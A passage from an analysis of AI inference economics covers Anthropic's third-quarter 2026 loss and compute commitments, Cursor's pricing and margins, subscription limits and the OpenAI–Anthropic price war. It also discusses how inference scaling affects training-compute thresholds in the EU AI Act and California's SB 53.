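After that profit, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million between July and September. Revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion, but the compute bill rose 77% to $9.9 billion, increasing from 48% of revenue to 58%.

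*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic blamed the loss on two expenses. It rented $5.0 billion of computing capacity at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

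The computing costs matter more for the economics of inference. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, the quarter's bill would have been about $8.2 billion, some $1.7 billion lower. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid for short-term capacity. If that premium accounted for the whole $1.7 billion, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic paid about 50% more than that.

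Price cuts explain about 2 of the 10 percentage points by which compute's share of Anthropic's revenue rose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without those reductions, compute would have been 56% of revenue.

The quarter's results don't show that answering customers' queries became less profitable. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, points out that the ratio of revenue to compute spending also counts compute used for other purposes, so a burst of training could produce the same fall. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay and the charitable charge, fell from 19% to 15%, but adjusted profit in dollars rose slightly. The $23.3 billion net loss isn't evidence of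 that decline either, because $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing.

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as data centres dedicated to it open. TechCrunch thought the fall in the margin was more likely a blip than a lasting problem. That is plausible if the new capacity arrives on time, but long contracts are also risky.

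### Paying for capacity in advance

Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. These commitments complicate the formula in which each extra token adds a fixed amount to the lab's costs.

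Take a lab that pays $4 million a month for enough chips to produce a trillion tokens, and charges $10 per million.

| Capacity sold | Cost per million tokens sold | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 | 60% |
| 80% | $5 | 50% |
| 40% | $10 | 0% |

When a lab has idle chips, a longer answer costs it almost nothing extra. Once the chips are busy, a longer answer displaces other work or forces the lab to rent more chips at short notice. If renting costs $6 per million tokens, the margin on the extra tokens is 40%. Inference scaling therefore hurts margins most when demand exceeds what the lab planned for. If demand falls short, the unused capacity hurts margins instead, and the lab would benefit from customers who want longer answers and pay by the token.

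In the second quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose 64% while its revenue rose 144%, and it made a profit. But in the third quarter, it needed more compute than it had reserved and paid extra.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that would be about $105 billion a year, compared with third-quarter compute spending of $39 billion at an annual rate. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would then need revenue of around $180 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter.

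Growth on that scale isn't absurd for a company whose quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it took in during the second quarter. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years, giving up some margin for steadier demand.

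Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that 70% by value of the $630 billion of contracts it examined were non-cancellable. Exceptions include a SpaceX contract for $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on at the end of September, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

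Future margins may also be harder to compare with today's. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the accounts treat these leases more like investments in equipment. A change in the reported margin could therefore reflect the new kind of contract as well as a change in the cost of inference.

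### The missing token figures

The filing leaves out the figures that would settle most of the dispute between Ord and Epoch. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it served, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

The $2.4 billion spent on serving customers in the first half is the number of queries times the average answer length times the cost per token, but Anthropic reports only the total. Its margin may have risen because tokens became much cheaper to produce, which would support Denain's position. It may also have risen because customers were willing to pay more for work that only the newest models could do, in which case competition could take away much of the margin.

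More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each, so outsiders can't compare the margin on those sales with the margin on direct sales.

Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require AI companies to report token volumes along with revenue and cost per token, using a common definition of a token. Oil and gas producers already have to report how much they produce, their average sale price and their average production cost.

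## Who pays for inference scaling, and what happens to competition and regulation?

A lab that charges by the token passes the cost of long reasoning on to its customers. Some customers build the model into a product that they sell for a flat monthly fee, so their margins shrink as answers get longer. Cursor, an AI code editor made by the startup Anysphere, ran into this problem in 2025.

### Cursor's flat price

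Cursor's $20 Pro plan used to include 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. A subscriber who used only that model therefore paid 8 cents a request. At $10 per million tokens, 8 cents covers 8,000 tokens, and an agent working on a large program can easily use more. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more than simple ones".

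On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced the request limit with a usage allowance. Pro subscribers got $20 worth of the leading models each month at API prices, the per-token rates that labs charge software developers, and could pay for more. Many expected the service to stop at the limit, as it had before, and ran up large bills. In early July, Cursor apologised for explaining the change badly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June.

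The new terms limited how much a heavy user could cost Cursor, but left little room for profit. Cursor sold extra usage at cost, and a subscriber who used the whole allowance paid $20 for $20 worth of tokens. Cursor could profit on the plan only from subscribers who left part of their allowance unused, or from discounts it got from the labs.

That August, *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported that Cursor's gross margin was negative, while similar software businesses usually have margins of 70% to 80%. The biggest losses came from individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily. Business contracts, which combined a fee per seat with charges for usage, had far better margins. Much of the money Cursor spent went to Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor.

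Cursor's gross margin was still −23% in the quarter ending January 2026, according to The Information, so each dollar of revenue cost $1.23 to deliver. By April it was slightly positive. Sacra credits Cursor's own Composer models and the routing of more requests to cheaper models. Accounting may also have helped. The Information cites Cursor as a startup that books some inference costs as marketing, which raises gross margin without reducing the overall loss.

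Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). Cursor pre-trained the model further to improve its knowledge of code, then ran large-scale RL on programming tasks, according to its research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot confirming that Cursor was using Kimi under a commercial agreement. The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base and costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents for performance and second for cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

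In the earlier formula, Cursor took on a training cost, F, to lower its cost per token, c. If training costs $10 million and saves $7.50 on every million tokens, it pays for itself after 1.3 trillion tokens. A popular coding product can process that many tokens, but a small application company may do better to use an open model without training it further.

In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought it, which gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips. Cursor said the two companies were already training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. Ord thought inference scaling might make room for smaller firms, but Cursor chose to join a company with its own data centres even though it had about $4 billion in annualised revenue by May.

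### What a $200 plan allows

The labs also sell flat-rate subscriptions with usage limits. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on several plans until it reached their weekly limits. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* reports the results for the two most expensive plans and SemiAnalysis's estimates of how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before the lab loses money.

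| | ChatGPT Pro 20x | Claude Max 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $200 | $200 |
| Full use at API prices | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| Share of allowance at which the lab breaks even | 5.7% | About 10% |
| Implied cost to the lab of full use | $3,500 | $2,000 |

The $14,000 is the tokens' API price, not OpenAI's cost. The last row is calculated from the break-even points. If using 5.7% of the allowance costs OpenAI $200, using all of it costs about $3,500. In both columns the implied cost is a quarter of the API price, so SemiAnalysis probably assumed a 75% margin on API sales for both labs. If Anthropic's reported 85% margin applied to these tokens, full use of Claude Max would cost the company $1,200, and it would break even at about 17% of the allowance.

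An earlier estimate was that a $200 Claude plan could use about $5,000 of compute a month, up from $2,000 the year before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* traces the figures to analyses by Cursor, a competitor of Anthropic, and notes that outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models. The $5,000 may well be closer to what Anthropic would charge for that usage through its API than to what the usage costs Anthropic.

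Even at SemiAnalysis's implied costs, OpenAI loses $3,300 a month on a ChatGPT subscriber who uses the full allowance. A subscriber who uses 1% of the allowance costs $35 and leaves OpenAI $165 of the subscription fee, so it takes 20 of these subscribers to cover the loss on one heavy user. The weekly limits cap that loss, which Cursor's old request limit didn't do.

The labs also give their heaviest users the best deal. The $200 plans offer four times the usage of the $100 plans for twice the price, so a lab breaks even when a subscriber uses half as large a share of the allowance as on the $100 plan. Willison noted in 2025 that few engineers could justify two $200 subscriptions, and that people who had chosen one were less likely to try a competitor. Some of the losses may therefore be a cost of keeping customers.

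Subscriptions supplied only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its other customers pay by usage, so they bear the cost of longer reasoning. TechSpot mentions a company that spent $500 million on Claude in one month, largely because it hadn't limited its employees' access. Customers have responded by capping use and sending routine work to cheaper models, which can reportedly cut a bill by up to 95%.

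### The price war

OpenAI cut the prices of all three of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026.

| Model | Date of cut | Old price per million output tokens | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, the cheapest | 30 July | $6 | $1.20 |
| Terra, the middle model | 30 July | $15 | $12 |
| Sol, the most capable | 21 August | $30 | $20 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to greater efficiency. It reports that Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs the models, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, those gains would cut costs by about 30%. OpenAI describes other efficiency work too, but Luna's price fell by 80%, so OpenAI either found much larger savings elsewhere or gave up some of its margin.

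Competition gave OpenAI a reason to cut prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the first cuts came three weeks after launch, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Sol cut was promotional, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) guarantees it only until 21 November. Anthropic also lowered the price of near-frontier performance. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that the company launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model.

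Some customers have moved work or spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a maker of human-resources software, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that the positions have since reversed, and attributes the change to OpenAI's lower prices. Rippling is only one company, and customers also switch for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

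Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by only about $600 million, Nolan reports. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have grown without them. The estimate covers lower prices on the business Anthropic kept, not sales lost to competitors.

### The ceiling from open weights

Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set prices without winning much of the market, because customers only need to be able to switch to them. Suppose an open model costs 20 cents per task and fails 10% of the time, and each failure costs $5 to fix. The average total cost is then 70 cents per task. If a lab's model fails 4% of the time, its failures cost an average of 20 cents per task, so the customer should pay up to 50 cents per task to use it.

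Labs can charge a much larger premium over open models for harder work. If each failure costs $100, and the open model fails half the time while the lab's model fails a fifth of the time, the lab's model is worth $30 more per task. That would explain why OpenAI cut Luna's price so much further than Sol's, since open models compete most directly for routine work. Some companies have already moved all their routine work to open models. Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant, switched all its traffic from Anthropic's models to the open-weight DeepSeek V4.

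Inference scaling can make open-weight models more attractive to companies like Cursor. Ord expected it to make them somewhat less important, since anyone who downloads one still has to pay to run it. But a company that uses a lab's model pays for inference too, plus the lab's margin. At an 85% margin, tokens that sell for $10 cost the lab $1.50. Another firm running an equally efficient open model could charge $3 and keep half. The more tokens each task takes, the more the customer saves by switching.

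### Who gets the best models

Ord also predicted that inference scaling would give wealthier users more capable AI, because they can pay for the extra computation that improves answers. He pointed out that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the models that used the most inference, and concluded that the era of roughly equal service was over.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The gap in cost per task can be wider if the stronger model also reasons for longer. Anyone could buy Fable by the token, so someone with a dollar could use the same model as a bank for a short question, though the bank could afford many more questions and much longer reasoning on each.

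The gap also closes quickly at any fixed level of performance, because the cost of reaching that level falls. OpenAI reports that Luna performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold, although benchmark scores tend to overstate the abilities of small models.

How much a year's delay matters depends on the use. Someone learning algebra loses little by having last year's best model, but a company defending its network loses more if the attackers have this year's. Ord's claim is right about the best AI on any given day, and the inequality does the most harm where people compete with each other.

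Some restrictions on access to models are unrelated to the price of inference. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several laws identify the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

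Ord argues that inference scaling weakens these thresholds because a model below a threshold can match the capability of one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷, or 1,000 times the pre-training. That fits his estimate that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training, which gives a gain of 81 to 10,000 times over four such increases. Even at the low end, the model would match one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU's threshold and just under California's.

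The model may not get that far, because the gains from extra tokens level off, and Ord agrees that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. But labs have been increasing how many tokens a model can use before the gains level off. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Inference scaling can be too expensive for mass use but affordable for someone who needs only a few answers. With 10,000 times the inference, an answer that used to cost half a cent costs $50, which no lab could afford for every question on a popular chatbot. Ord similarly argues that high inference costs make a stolen model less valuable to a thief who wants to run a business with it, but barely hinder someone seeking information about biological weapons.

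How much of this escapes the law depends on what counts as training.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning before release | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Modifying an existing model | Can make the modifier responsible as a provider | Adds to the original training total |
| Inference for users after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

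Under the EU Act's recitals, a model's compute total includes all computation meant to improve it before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so Ord treats inference during training as part of that total. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. Under that rule, a company in Cursor's position would apparently have to add its own training compute to Moonshot's.

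Counting RL compute puts some of the models that Ord is worried about over regulatory thresholds. A lab that uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and the same again for RL crosses California's threshold, although neither stage would alone. But if the first round of RL adds only about 1% to training compute, as Ord guesses, it can improve a model a lot while barely moving it towards the threshold.

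Supporters of thresholds can reply that the thresholds were only meant as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Ord cites, recommends using them to pick out models for closer examination. Ord doesn't want to abandon them either. The models with the most training also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed them. The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, because a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk and the AI Office can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. SB 53 grants no such power.

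California's law has a revenue test, but it doesn't fill the gap because it applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Of those developers, the ones with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. A company whose models all stay below the compute threshold is outside the law, whatever its revenue. Ord sees a stronger case for regulating companies as a whole because labs can also use inference to improve models they haven't released. He reads the EU Act's threshold as requiring oversight only when a model goes on the European market.

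Lawmakers could instead lower the threshold for models trained to make heavy use of inference. Ord suggests 10²⁴ operations of pre-training for those models and 10²⁶ for others, but he admits this would make the threshold less clear-cut. Monitoring inference directly would be even harder, because it can be spread across many data centres, while a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place.

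That leaves tests of what a model can do. Ord recommends running them with a large inference budget, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference into account. The result depends on the budget, because a model that can't complete a dangerous task with $1 of reasoning may complete it with $1,000. If the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 at the time of the test will cost about $6 two years later.
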